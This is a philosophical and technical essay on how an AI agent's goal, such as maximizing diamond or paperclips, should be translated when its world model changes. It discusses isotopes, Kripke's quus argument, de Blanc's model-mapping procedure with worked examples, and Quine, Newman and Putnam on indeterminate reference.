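The case that "carbon" already covered carbon-14 is stronger than the case that "jade" already covered jadeite. Carbon-14 makes the same bonds as other carbon, and chemists used the word to explain bonds. The alternative of sorting atoms by weight works badly. Massimi cites the philosopher Robin Hendry's observation that isotopes of different elements can have the same atomic weight. Carbon-14 and nitrogen-14 do, for example, and a chemist who grouped them together would learn very little about how either behaves.

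On the other hand, chemists also believed that all carbon atoms weigh the same, which favours a single isotope. The outcome was not obvious at the time either. Soon after the discovery of isotopes, Kasimir Fajans argued for treating them as different elements, while Friedrich Paneth wanted chemists to keep treating them as the same element. Paneth's classification won and was probably the better one for chemistry, which gives some reason to interpret the older word that way. In the type-6 machine's case, there is less evidence, but it supports the same interpretation, because all the machine's rules for type 6 concern bonding.

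Arbital suggests splitting this into two problems. The first is how a machine would redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or at least how it could be sure of including carbon-12. The second is how it should decide whether the other isotopes count as carbon, which Arbital treats as a question of value that could involve many considerations. A machine could solve the first problem and still have a gap in its goal.

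The size of the gap depends on the isotope. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which is stable. An atom counts as diamond only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon, so if "carbon" meant only carbon-12, the fraction of atoms in the interior of a natural diamond that counted would be about

0.989⁵ ≈ 0.946.

The narrow reading therefore lowers the score by about 5 per cent, enough to give the machine a reason to separate the isotopes before making any diamond. Carbon-14 matters much less. It is rare, and its half-life of about 5,730 years gives each atom an average life of about 8,270 years. Since the goal counts the time that atoms spend bound, a carbon-14 atom could contribute on average less than 1 per cent of what a carbon-12 atom contributes over a million years, so the machine would strongly prefer carbon-12 whether or not carbon-14 counted.

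### Very small paperclips

"Paperclip" has gaps that nobody needs new physics to find. Two natural criteria are the familiar shape and the ability to hold sheets of paper together, and they come apart easily:

| Object | Shape of a paperclip? | Able to hold paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Bent steel wire one micron long | Yes | No |
| Full-sized clip of chalk that snaps when opened | Yes | No |
| Plastic triangle that grips pages | No | Yes |
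| Ordinary clip after the machine has used up all the paper | Yes | Only if there were any paper |

People in offices have never needed to decide whether a one-micron clip, about a hundredth as long as a sheet of paper is thick, is a paperclip. Some might say it isn't, because it could never hold paper together, while others might call it a very small paperclip, just as the chairs in a dolls' house are very small chairs.

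A paperclip maximizer would need to settle it at once. An ordinary clip is about 33 millimetres long, or 33,000 times the length of the micron clip. If the machine shrinks the design in every dimension, the steel in one ordinary clip makes

33,000³ ≈ 36 trillion

micron clips. If they count, making full-sized clips is an absurd waste of steel. If they don't, making micron clips achieves nothing. A gap that hardly matters to ordinary users can thus decide almost everything a maximizer does, because it searches for the cheapest thing that counts, and the cheapest candidates are often the doubtful ones.

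"Diamond" has fewer gaps of this kind than "paperclip". Protons come in whole numbers, so no gradual series of atoms connects carbon to nitrogen, but a clip can be any length between a micron and 33 millimetres. Diamond also has an internal structure that scientists can investigate, whereas research on paperclips would not reveal a hidden structure that the micron clip has or lacks. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively correct that words for artefacts, such as "chair" and "car", have open texture, and say that the received view exempts words like "gold".

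But "diamond" is precise partly because the designers defined it, and their definition closes a gap by departing from what people ordinarily mean by the word. For example, neopentane is a gas whose molecules each contain a central carbon atom bound to four other carbon atoms, so by the definition every molecule contains one atom's worth of diamond.

The comparison also changes when a new theory of physics replaces the old one. "Paperclip" hardly depends on what matter is made of, so people could go on counting paperclips after almost any revolution in physics. "Diamond" depends on atoms and bonds, and a theory that replaced these could reopen the question of what counts as diamond. So "paperclip" has more gaps before any change of model, but "diamond" is more likely to acquire an important one when the model changes.

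### Plus and quus

Waismann exempted mathematics. Ogleznev explains that Waismann thought mathematical concepts had a "closed texture" because a definition can cover every case. A goal such as finding large prime numbers would then have no gaps. An argument in Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) casts doubt on even this exemption.

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, quus:

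x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. In Kripke's example, the function "quus" matches plus for those numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. All of this person's past sums fit both functions, so if they meant quus, the answer to 68 + 57 that fits their past use is 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about them makes it plus that they meant, not how anyone could know which function they meant. If there is no such fact, no finite record of use fixes the right answer in any new case, however ordinary.

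Having learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, doesn't determine what a person means by "add", because they have counted only finitely many heaps, and "count" might mean something that differs from counting when the heaps are larger. Their dispositions to answer don't determine it either. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and people are disposed to make mistakes, which would have to count as correct if dispositions alone fixed the meaning.

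Kripke argued that the same problem arises for machines, even though we can read their programs. A real machine has finite memory and parts that wear out, and we can't call something a malfunction unless we already know which function the machine was supposed to compute. Suppose a diamond maximizer stores its count of atoms in 32 bits, so the counter reaches 4,294,967,295 and then returns to zero. The designers would say that the machine's goal is as much diamond as possible and that the reset is a bug. But the hardware is equally consistent with the goal of getting the count as close as possible to that number without passing it. Researchers who train agents face a milder version of this problem when the training fits several goals.

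Kripke's response on Wittgenstein's behalf was to accept that no fact about an individual settles whether they mean plus. We say that someone means plus when their answers agree with those of a community that does addition. On this view, a lone machine seems to have no definite goal, though its designers could perhaps serve as its community.

Others think there is a fact about what is meant. Some appeal to what the person or machine would be disposed to do with unlimited memory and no faults, but they then have to say what counts as a fault without assuming which function is meant. David Lewis held that plus is a more natural function than quus, and that naturalness helps determine what people mean. Kripke had rejected an appeal to simplicity because it can only help us choose between hypotheses if there is already a fact for them to be about. Lewis's proposal avoids that objection by making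 naturalness part of what constitutes the fact. John McDowell rejected the sceptic's view that every rule needs an interpretation before anyone can follow it. A sceptic who concludes that no word has a definite meaning also has trouble stating that conclusion, since its words would have no definite meaning either.

Shapiro and Roberts deny that open texture leads to this scepticism. They argue that it would only if a word's meaning had to settle its application in every possible circumstance, and that a word needs to be clear only in the situations where people actually use it. That is a good answer to anyone who infers from giant cats that "cat" means nothing, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, whose example is a routine sum.

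The sceptic's argument can't support the dissolution thesis, because it applies equally to an agent whose world model never changes. If no fact makes "plus" mean plus, no fact makes the type-6 machine's "carbon" mean carbon, even while its model stays the same. The word might mean "carbon until the trillionth atom, and silicon after that". The same problem would affect every goal, whether it is about prime numbers or souls, and whether a person or a machine has it.

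Carbon-14 can therefore be a special problem only if the sceptic is wrong, and whether it is one depends on where the sceptic's argument fails. If Lewis is right that naturalness rules out quus, it may also favour atoms with six protons over carbon-12 alone as the meaning of "carbon". If agreement in a community's practice rules out quus, carbon-14 could remain an open case, because nobody had a practice of classifying isotopes before they were discovered.

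## Constructing a best-fit mapping from the new model to the old

To test the best-fit view, we need a way to compare mappings between the old and new models. De Blanc proposed one for a simple class of models. It matches a new state with an old one to the extent that the models' predictions about the two states agree, so it requires no theory of what words mean.

### Two models and two maps

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent sends out a motor symbol such as "move left". The world then enters a state that depends on this symbol and on the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends only on the new state. Chance can play a part in both steps. Two kinds of matrix describe a model with n states completely:

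- For each motor symbol x there is an n × n transition matrix Tˣ. Each column gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent does x in the state for that column.
- A single sensor matrix A has one row for each sensor symbol. Each column gives the probabilities of the symbols in one state.

Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 marks the new one. Both models use the same motor and sensor symbols, since these belong to the agent's body.

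The translation map φ is also a matrix, in which each column gives one new state's probability distribution over the old states. If U is the old utility function, the carried-over function is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in its column. For example, if φ maps a new state to two old states with probability 1/2 each, and their utilities are 0 and 10, the new state has utility 5.

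De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for their labels, φ should be an isomorphism, a relabelling that turns one model into the other.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

The third requirement matters most in practice, because an agent has no reason to replace a model with an identical one. De Blanc expects it to apply often, since two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

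To make φ as much like an isomorphism as possible, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it need not be an exact inverse. He then borrows bisimulation from computer science, which requires that each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model with the old one, the agent translates the new state with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and in the other direction φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

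De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero when the two are the same. If one outcome is certain to happen and the approximation gives it probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q). For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The best maps are the pair φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

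Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms here follow the paper's running text, because those in its displayed formula multiply matrices of incompatible sizes.

The sum supplies the measure of nearness that Lewis's rule for theoretical terms lacked. The sum has no separate term for causal contact with samples, so two machines with the same pair of models would get the same maps, even if one had learned its chemistry on Earth and the other on Twin Earth.

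### The corridor

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells, from left to right, have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

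Intuitively, the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", it might stand one step short of the end, in the cell that is fourth from the left, as the old goal cell was.

His program searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and making small improvements until none is left to make. It found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves. The best result from ten runs had this φ:

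| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new model's end cells correspond to the old model's end cells, and its middle cell is about equally likely to be either of the old interior cells. In the other direction, φ⁻¹ maps old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to the new middle cell with probability 0.270. The probabilities for old cell 3 are almost a mirror image of these.

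The fit is imperfect. If the agent moves left from the middle cell, it always arrives in new cell 2. To predict this from the old model, we translate the middle cell as old cell 2 or 3, move left to old cell 1 or 2, and translate back. This gives new cell 2 a probability of 0.496 × 0.715 ≈ 0.355, which adds ln(1/0.355) ≈ 1.04 to the sum.

The sum is about 6.9. Maps that translated each state as an equal chance of every state in the other model would score about 36. No maps could score zero, because moving right can take the agent to four cells in the new model but only three in the old one, and three cells can't represent four destinations without error.

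Applying φ to the goal gives the new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end, as intuition suggests. But this is an easy test, because the goal coincides with something the agent can see. Any map that makes A₀φ equal to A₁ must match the right end with the right end, whatever the transition matrices contain. The same φ gives less obvious results for goals that the agent's sensors can't check directly:

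| Goal in the old corridor | Utilities of old cells 1–4 | Carried-over utilities of new cells 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in cell 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |

Old cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different cells. Under the carried-over goal, the cell next to the right end scores higher, and the third cell from the left gets half credit. That seems reasonable, but nothing in the agent's history shows that it cared about being near the right end.

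### What "a best fit exists" can mean

For finite models, a best fit always exists in the sense that some pair of maps minimizes this sum. The entries of the two maps are probabilities, so the possible pairs form a closed and bounded set, and the sum reaches a minimum on it. But the same argument applies to any two finite models that use the same symbols, even if they describe different buildings, so the existence of a best fit doesn't show that the models describe the same thing.

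Even the φ with the lowest value may fit badly. Each column of φ has to add up to 1, so every new state must be mapped to some mixture of old states, even if it corresponds to none of them. Tegmark's machine would therefore get a translation for its goal about souls. If every state in its old model contained souls, every state in its new model would inherit some of their utility. A designer could prevent this by rejecting any fit that scored above some limit, but de Blanc proposes no such limit.

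An agent using the specifications in *Model-based Utility Functions* can find that nothing in its learned model matches its goal. If the goal is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", this is the right result if John Smith never existed. The paper therefore treats the specification as a prior assumption about the environment that must be true for the agent to function properly.

De Blanc's sum can also fail to rank the maps. Suppose the corridor agent's camera can register darkness, but no state in the old model produces it, and in the new model the middle cell is dark. The middle column of A₁ gives darkness a probability of 1. The middle column of A₀φ gives it 0 for every φ, because φ can only mix old states and none of them produces darkness. This adds ln(1/0), which is infinite, to the score of every pair of maps, so a map that matches right with right scores no better than one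 that matches right with left.

The sum has a finite minimum exactly when the two models allow the same set of percepts. An agent's two models may well fail this condition, since an observation that the old model ruled out is a good reason to adopt a new model. The corridor agent must have had such a reason; perhaps it took three steps right from the left end and didn't see the right end. Its score stays finite only because the sum compares single steps and single percepts, and "neither end" is a possible percept in both models.

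A designer could repair this by giving every old state a small chance of producing any percept. If each old cell registers darkness with a probability of one in a million, the dark cell adds ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 to the score of every pair, and the choice between the maps still depends on the other terms. But if the designer had set the rate at two in a million for one old cell, translating the dark cell as that cell would lower the score by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an arbitrary allowance for camera error could affect what the goal was about.

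### The choice of measure

Which mapping is best also depends on how we measure fit. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. If an outcome is certain and the approximation gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, but swapping the truth and the approximation makes it infinite. The commenter wondered whether this would make an agent's changes of ontology erratic.

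The corridor shows how much the measure can matter. A simpler one adds up the probability that each prediction gives to wrong outcomes. There are 27 predictions to check, of which 18 are about movement and 9 about percepts. The lowest possible total is 4, and several pairs of maps reach it, including these two:

| New cells 1–5 become old cells | Old cells 1–4 become new cells | Wrong predictions | New cells with utility 1 |
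|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | Cell 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | Cells 4 and 5 |

An agent using the lower pair would be as satisfied one step short of the right end as at the right end itself, which is close to the possibility that de Blanc thought far-fetched. His measure gives both pairs an infinite score because each assigns probability zero to something that happens. It favours maps that spread probability over more than one old cell, such as the one that splits the middle cell between two old cells.

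A defender of the best-fit view could reply that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the better measure. It does penalise confident mistakes heavily, which suits an agent that will bet on its predictions. But that is a reason to use it for prediction, and the old goal included no instruction to interpret it by whichever map predicts best. The sum also weights every action and state equally. If the agent had two buttons that both meant "left", errors about moving left would count twice, and the best maps might change even though the corridor and the goal had not.

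In easy cases these choices won't matter. Any sensible measure would match the type-6 machine's carbon with six-proton nuclei rather than with lead, because lead behaves differently in almost every reaction the machine has modeled. The measure is most likely to decide the outcome when two candidates fit about equally well, and those are the cases where the goal's content was in doubt.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is impractical to compute for large models. It doesn't handle cases where the agent gets new sensors or motors, the two models use time steps of different lengths, or states vary continuously. Another commenter in the online discussion thought it premature to look for specific algorithms when choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. But the attempt is useful partly because it makes some of those problems precise enough to calculate.

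### When new states are finer than old ones

Colthurst (2013) raised a different objection, which applies even if everyone agrees on φ. Suppose an agent believes that its world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along it as possible, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map, φ(x) = floor(x/10), divides the new number by ten and rounds down. The carried-over utility is then a step function, in which positions 10 to 19 are all worth 1 and the value jumps to 2 at position 20.

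Colthurst doubts that this is what the agent really wants. An agent that wants to get far along the line should presumably prefer 19 to 10. He suggests a smooth function such as x/10. Subtracting 0.45 from this gives (x − 4.5)/10, whose average over each block of ten positions is exactly the old utility of that block. The staircase has the same averages, so both functions agree with everything the agent used to value. They disagree about a choice between position 19 for certain and an even chance of 10 and 20:

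| Option | Staircase: floor(x/10) | Smooth: (x − 4.5)/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Position 20 | 2 | 1.55 |
| Even chance of 10 and 20 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Position 19 for certain | 1 | 1.45 |

With the staircase, the agent takes the gamble. With the smooth function, it takes the sure thing.

A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the carried-over utility can change gradually. For example, φ could translate position 17 as old position 1 with probability 0.75 and old position 2 with probability 0.25. Position 17 would then have a utility of 1.25, the same as on the smooth function. The corridor result is similar, since the goal of getting as far right as possible gave the middle cell a utility of 1.5.

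The reply works for most of the line but not at its ends. Under any φ, stochastic or not, the utility of a new state is a weighted average of old utilities, so it can't be higher than the highest of them, which is 9. The smooth function gives all five positions from 95 to 99 utilities above 9, rising to 9.45 at position 99, but φ can give each of them at most 9. An agent with that utility function would have no reason to go on from 95 to 99, although its goal was to get as far as possible.

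Colthurst proposes choosing the new utility function in a different way. The designers give the agent a prior probability distribution over utility functions, and the agent picks the most probable one whose average over each block equals the old utility. The prior expresses what he calls meta-preferences. He suggests three kinds:

- *Smoothness:* states that the agent can easily move between should have similar utilities.
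- *Symmetry:* if a transformation of the states leaves the effects of the agent's actions unchanged, it should leave utilities unchanged too.
- *Simplicity:* short, fast programs should be able to compute the utilities.

Many utility functions have the same block averages. For example, a function that gave position 10 a utility of 10 and positions 11 to 19 a utility of 0 would also average 1 over that block. Smoothness rules out this function and favours the straight line over the staircase. Simplicity may not favour the line, because a program can compute the staircase with a single integer division. The result therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives each meta-preference. The plain average also assumes that all ten positions in a block are equally likely. If they aren't, the agent should weight them by probability, as in Demski's constraint on the desirability of diamonds with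 and without carbon-14.

Colthurst does not think mathematics can supply the meta-preferences, and he considers it the designers' job to provide good ones along with a good utility function. Suppose a robot is risk-averse about one resource, preferring a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much, and then discovers a second resource. Its attitude to risk for the new resource will depend on its meta-preferences and on what it learns about exchanging one resource for the other, and he says that no answer is right in advance. If the designers provide good meta-preferences before the discovery, a fact about the agent helps settle what its goal covers. If the agent has no meta-preferences, several utility functions remain compatible with everything it valued before.

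His smaller objection is to constructing φ at all. A scientist rarely learns only that the old list of states was wrong. The evidence for a new list usually also suggests how the two are related. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also included a rule for combining them:

w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²).

For two velocities of 0.6c in the same direction, special relativity gives a combined velocity of about 0.88c, while the old theory gives 1.2c. At everyday speeds the two theories give almost the same answer, so physicists did not need to search through all possible maps between them.

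This is a good point about most discoveries, and it makes the corridor example look artificial, since a real agent would probably learn where the extra cell was. But relativity related the old "mass" to two new quantities just as clearly and still did not determine which of them a goal about mass should follow.

### Later results on existence and uniqueness

More recent formal work replaces de Blanc's search with theorems, most of which guarantee a translation only under certain conditions. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) considers two people whose languages let them describe different possibilities. It sets out three conditions for a consistent translation between the languages, including that it should preserve negation as far as the two people's awareness allows. A translation that meets all three exists exactly when there is a joint set of states that each language describes incompletely.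 Carbon and its isotopes fit this well, because "a carbon atom" is an incomplete description of a carbon-14 atom. But a four-cell corridor isn't an incomplete description of a five-cell one, and replacing a false model may leave only approximate translations. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives other conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents' models.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) has a more encouraging result for agents that learn their models. If the agent's behaviour gives it enough predictable signal, and it varies its actions enough in each state, the best learned model matches the true hidden state up to a rotation or reflection (an orthogonal transformation). Two models of the same hidden state that both met these conditions would therefore differ only by such a transformation, and translating a goal between them would be straightforward. The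 result doesn't cover replacing a model whose states were the wrong ones.

*Savage's theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2018) extends Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences between actions, to agents that become aware of new outcomes or states of nature. It shows that six axioms give an essentially unique set of probabilities and utilities. When awareness changes, the utilities of unaffected outcomes change only by an affine transformation, in which every utility u becomes au + b for the same a and b. If a is positive, the agent's preferences among these outcomes stay the same. But diamond is an affected outcome for a machine that has just learned about isotopes, so the rule doesn't cover it. The theorem also takes the agent's preferences as given, so it can describe the machine's new preferences but can't derive them from its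 old goal.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) discusses agents that expect to refine their options and values. Under its refinement reflection principle, an agent's current valuation of an act should equal its expected valuation after more careful thought. This resembles Colthurst's constraint but constrains the result less. For example, an agent that values an act at 10 can satisfy the principle if it expects to value the act later at either 8 or 12, with equal probability. The principle makes the agent's expectations consistent but doesn't imply that either later value is correct.

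A goal can also be defined in a way that avoids translation. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* replaces the labels of states with "instrumental states". An instrumental state gives the probabilities of the world's responses to anything the agent might do. Every world model that uses the same actions and observations implies such probabilities, so a reward function over instrumental states applies to all of them without translation. The agent needn't be able to observe the reward at the time. In the post's example, a paperclip maximizer works levers on a closed box with metal, machinery and mice inside. Opening the shutter would let it see the metal but would also ruin any paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. A theorem in the post shows that for every such reward function that meets certain continuity and consistency conditions, there is an experiment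 that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

A drawback of this approach is that two situations must have the same value if no experiment could tell them apart. The original problem also reappears at the start, when designers write the reward function, because they would naturally write it in the terms of one model. Extending that function to all instrumental states is like extending a linear function known only along the line y = 0, where it equals x. The functions x, x + y and x − 5y all fit. We could choose the smallest extension, but according to the post, it is usually not unique under the natural measures of size in this setting. For example, if the size of x + cy is the larger of 1 and |c|, every c from −1 to 1 gives an equally small extension. The post's other suggestion is to choose the extension with the shortest program, which is again a preference for simplicity, like Colthurst's.

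A good fit can also preserve everything except the point of the goal. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, trained simulated robots to imitate robots with different bodies. Their problem is like an ontological crisis in that the two robots' states are of different kinds and nobody supplies a translation. They matched the states by comparing distances within each robot's own space. If u(x, y) is the extent to which state x of the first robot corresponds to state y of the second, the best match minimizes

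Σ |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

so that states that are close together for one robot correspond to states that are close together for the other. They proved that if the two robots' environments have the same structure, the best-fitting behaviour will be the same as an optimal one up to an isometry, a transformation that keeps all distances the same.

The method worked on a maze and its mirror image. It also transferred the skill of swinging a pendulum upright to a pole on a cart, although it takes three numbers to describe the pendulum's states and actions together and five to describe the cart's. In the hardest test, a walking robot learned from a single demonstration of a robot cheetah running forward. The walker learned to move like a cheetah, but whether it went forward or backward depended on the random seed used in training. Running backward preserves the distances between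 states, so by this measure it fit as well as running forward.

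## Why more than one mapping can fit equally well

A tie like the one between running forward and running backward can arise in a model with only two states.

### Two rooms

An agent's world model contains two rooms, A and B. At each step, the agent can wait or switch rooms. Its camera gives it the same percept in both. Its goal is to be in room A, which has utility 1, while room B has utility 0. The agent then replaces this model with one that is identical except that the rooms are labeled X and Y.

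The straight map translates X as A and Y as B, and the swapped map does the reverse. Under either map, waiting leaves the agent where it is, switching takes it to the other room, and the percept never changes. Both maps therefore score zero, the best possible score on de Blanc's measure, and no other map does. But the goal becomes being in X under the straight map and being in Y under the swapped map.

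The agent could average the two maps, treating each room as equally likely to be A. Both rooms would then have utility 0.5, so the agent wouldn't care which one it was in. The averaged map fits worse than either original, because it predicts that an agent waiting in X has an even chance of ending up in Y. The averaged map's score is 8 ln 2, or about 5.5.

De Blanc wanted a map that ignores the labels and is an isomorphism when the two models are identical, but no map here does both. Only the labels distinguish X from Y, so only the average ignores them, and the average is not an isomorphism. His hill-climbing program would presumably settle on the straight or the swapped map depending on its random starting values, so two copies of the same agent could end up with opposite goals. The two readings of "mass" led to the same choices in most cases on a laboratory bench, but these two maps rank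 the rooms in opposite orders, and the agent has nothing else to choose between.

If one room in each model has a lamp, the mapping that pairs the two lit rooms fits better than the one that pairs each lit room with a dark one. Suppose the lamp is in room A in the old model and room X in the new one. The camera registers light 99 per cent of the time in the lit room and 1 per cent in the dark one.

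| Map | Score without a lamp | Score with a lamp | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 18.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even a very faint lamp would be enough to distinguish the two maps. If the camera registered light 51 per cent of the time in one room and 49 per cent in the other, the swapped map would score only 0.003, but the straight map would still fit better.

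The lamp has nothing to do with the goal, though, and matching the rooms by it can give the wrong result. Suppose someone carries the lamp to the other room before the agent learns its new model. The best map still matches the lit room in the old model with the lit room in the new one, so the agent now goes to the room it used to call B.

De Blanc's corridor had no such tie between mappings, because "left" and "right" are different motor symbols. A realistic world model may also be too detailed to have an exact symmetry. But arguments by W. V. O. Quine, Max Newman and Hilary Putnam don't need symmetry, because they reinterpret a theory's properties and relations along with its objects.

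### Quine's proxy functions

Quine imagined a foreign speaker who says "Gavagai" when rabbits are around. Wherever there are rabbits, there are also undetached parts of rabbits and time-slices of rabbits. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, even when the translation of the whole sentence is settled, there is no fact about which of these the word refers to.

His more general argument uses what he called a proxy function. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes his definition of it as "any explicit one-to-one transformation" of the objects in our supposed universe. The argument goes as follows:

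1. Choose a rule that gives every object a proxy, with no two objects sharing one.
2. Reinterpret each name so that it refers to the proxy of whatever it named before.
3. Reinterpret each predicate so that it applies to the proxies of the things it applied to before.
4. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence that was true is still true and every sentence that was false is still false.

A set of teaching notes, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), illustrates this with the sentence "Harry is tall". Each object is replaced by a proxy, which is the whole world minus that object. "Harry" now refers to the whole world minus Harry, and "is tall" applies to anything that is the whole world minus a tall thing. The sentence is true under the new interpretation exactly when it is true under the old one.

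We could reinterpret the type-6 machine in the same way. Each of its carbon tokens might stand for a carbon atom or for the whole universe minus that atom. There are equally many of each, so a machine that counts them gets the same total on either reading. If we translate the bonds in the same way, every possible future keeps its score, and the machine still turns coal into diamond. So the reference of "carbon" may be indeterminate in Quine's sense even though the goal's ranking of outcomes is not. Swapping the two rooms, however, reverses the ranking.

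The rabbits look like a harder case, because a machine that maximized time-slices of rabbits would try to make rabbits live longer, while one that maximized the number of rabbits born might not. Quine could also reinterpret the words for counting, so that "two gavagai" means slices belonging to two different rabbits. That would make the sentences agree again, but it would also remove the difference between the goals.

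*Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* argues that proxy functions do not preserve the relations between objects and experience, contrary to Quine's claim. For example, Harry reflects the light by which we see him, but his proxy, the rest of the universe, does not. A defender of Quine could reply by reinterpreting "reflects" too, and whether that reply is fair became the main issue in the debate about Putnam.

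### Newman's objection to pure structure

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that we would then know almost nothing about them.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. In Newman's example, we map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, even though dots joined by lines are different from people who know each other.

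Now suppose we know only that some relation gives the world a structure W. Newman's argument is short:

1. Take any collection with as many members as W requires.
2. Pair its members with the positions in W.
3. Define a relation that holds between two members exactly when W has a link between their positions.
4. The collection now has structure W under that relation.

From the claim that the world has structure W under some relation, we can learn only how many things there are, apart from what logic implies. For example, suppose four people form a ring in which each knows two of the others. Any four stones have the same structure under a suitably chosen relation.

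Newman showed that the problem remains even if we exclude made-up relations like the one between the stones. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Suppose a structure links one object, *a*, to each of three others, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces the required links, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. We also can't allow only important relations, because if we know nothing about the relations except which things they connect, we have no basis for calling one more important than another. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested the relation of being next to each other in space and time.

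His objection shows how much de Blanc's procedure depends on the agent's body. Suppose the corridor agent could match new motor and sensor symbols with different old ones, pairing "left" with "right" and the percept of the left end with the percept of the right end. A mirror image of the best map would then have exactly the same score as the map itself, and the agent would go to the left end of the longer corridor. De Blanc rules this out by using the same symbols in both models. They count as the same because they belong to the same wheels and camera, which is a fact about the agent's body rather than the structure of the models.

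A similar problem arises when trying to identify which algorithm a neural network implements. A theorem shows that if the maps between algorithms and networks are unrestricted, essentially any algorithm can be fitted to any network.

### Putnam's arguments

Kulic (2007), in *Reference and Reinterpretation*, treats Newman's objection as a forerunner of Putnam's model-theoretic argument. Putnam wanted to refute a view he called metaphysical realism, on which even a theory that was ideal by every test we could apply might be false. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argued as follows:

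1. Let T be an ideal theory. It is consistent, gets every observation right and is as simple and elegant as anyone could want.
2. Suppose that the world has infinitely many pieces and that T implies this.
3. By a theorem of logic, T has a model of every infinite size. (A model here is a set of objects, with relations among them, that makes every sentence of T true.) Choose one with as many objects as the world has pieces.
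4. Pair each object in the model with a piece of the world, and copy the model's relations across.
5. The words of T now refer to pieces of the world in such a way that everything in T is true.

If the world has finitely many pieces, a model with the same number of objects also provides an interpretation that fits the theory and all the observations. Someone might object that its referents are not the ones we intended, but Putnam asked what "intended" could mean when the interpretation already fits both.

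Bas van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* illustrates the argument with a language whose only non-logical word is "water". A theory in this language states that, for every number N, at least N things are water and at least N are not. In an infinite universe with only finitely many samples of water, the theory would be false if "water" meant water. But it is true if we divide everything in that universe into two infinite groups and let "water" refer to one of them. The word obviously doesn't mean that, so the example seems to refute Putnam, but van Fraassen points out that such examples only move the dispute to the constraints that Putnam admits on an acceptable interpretation.

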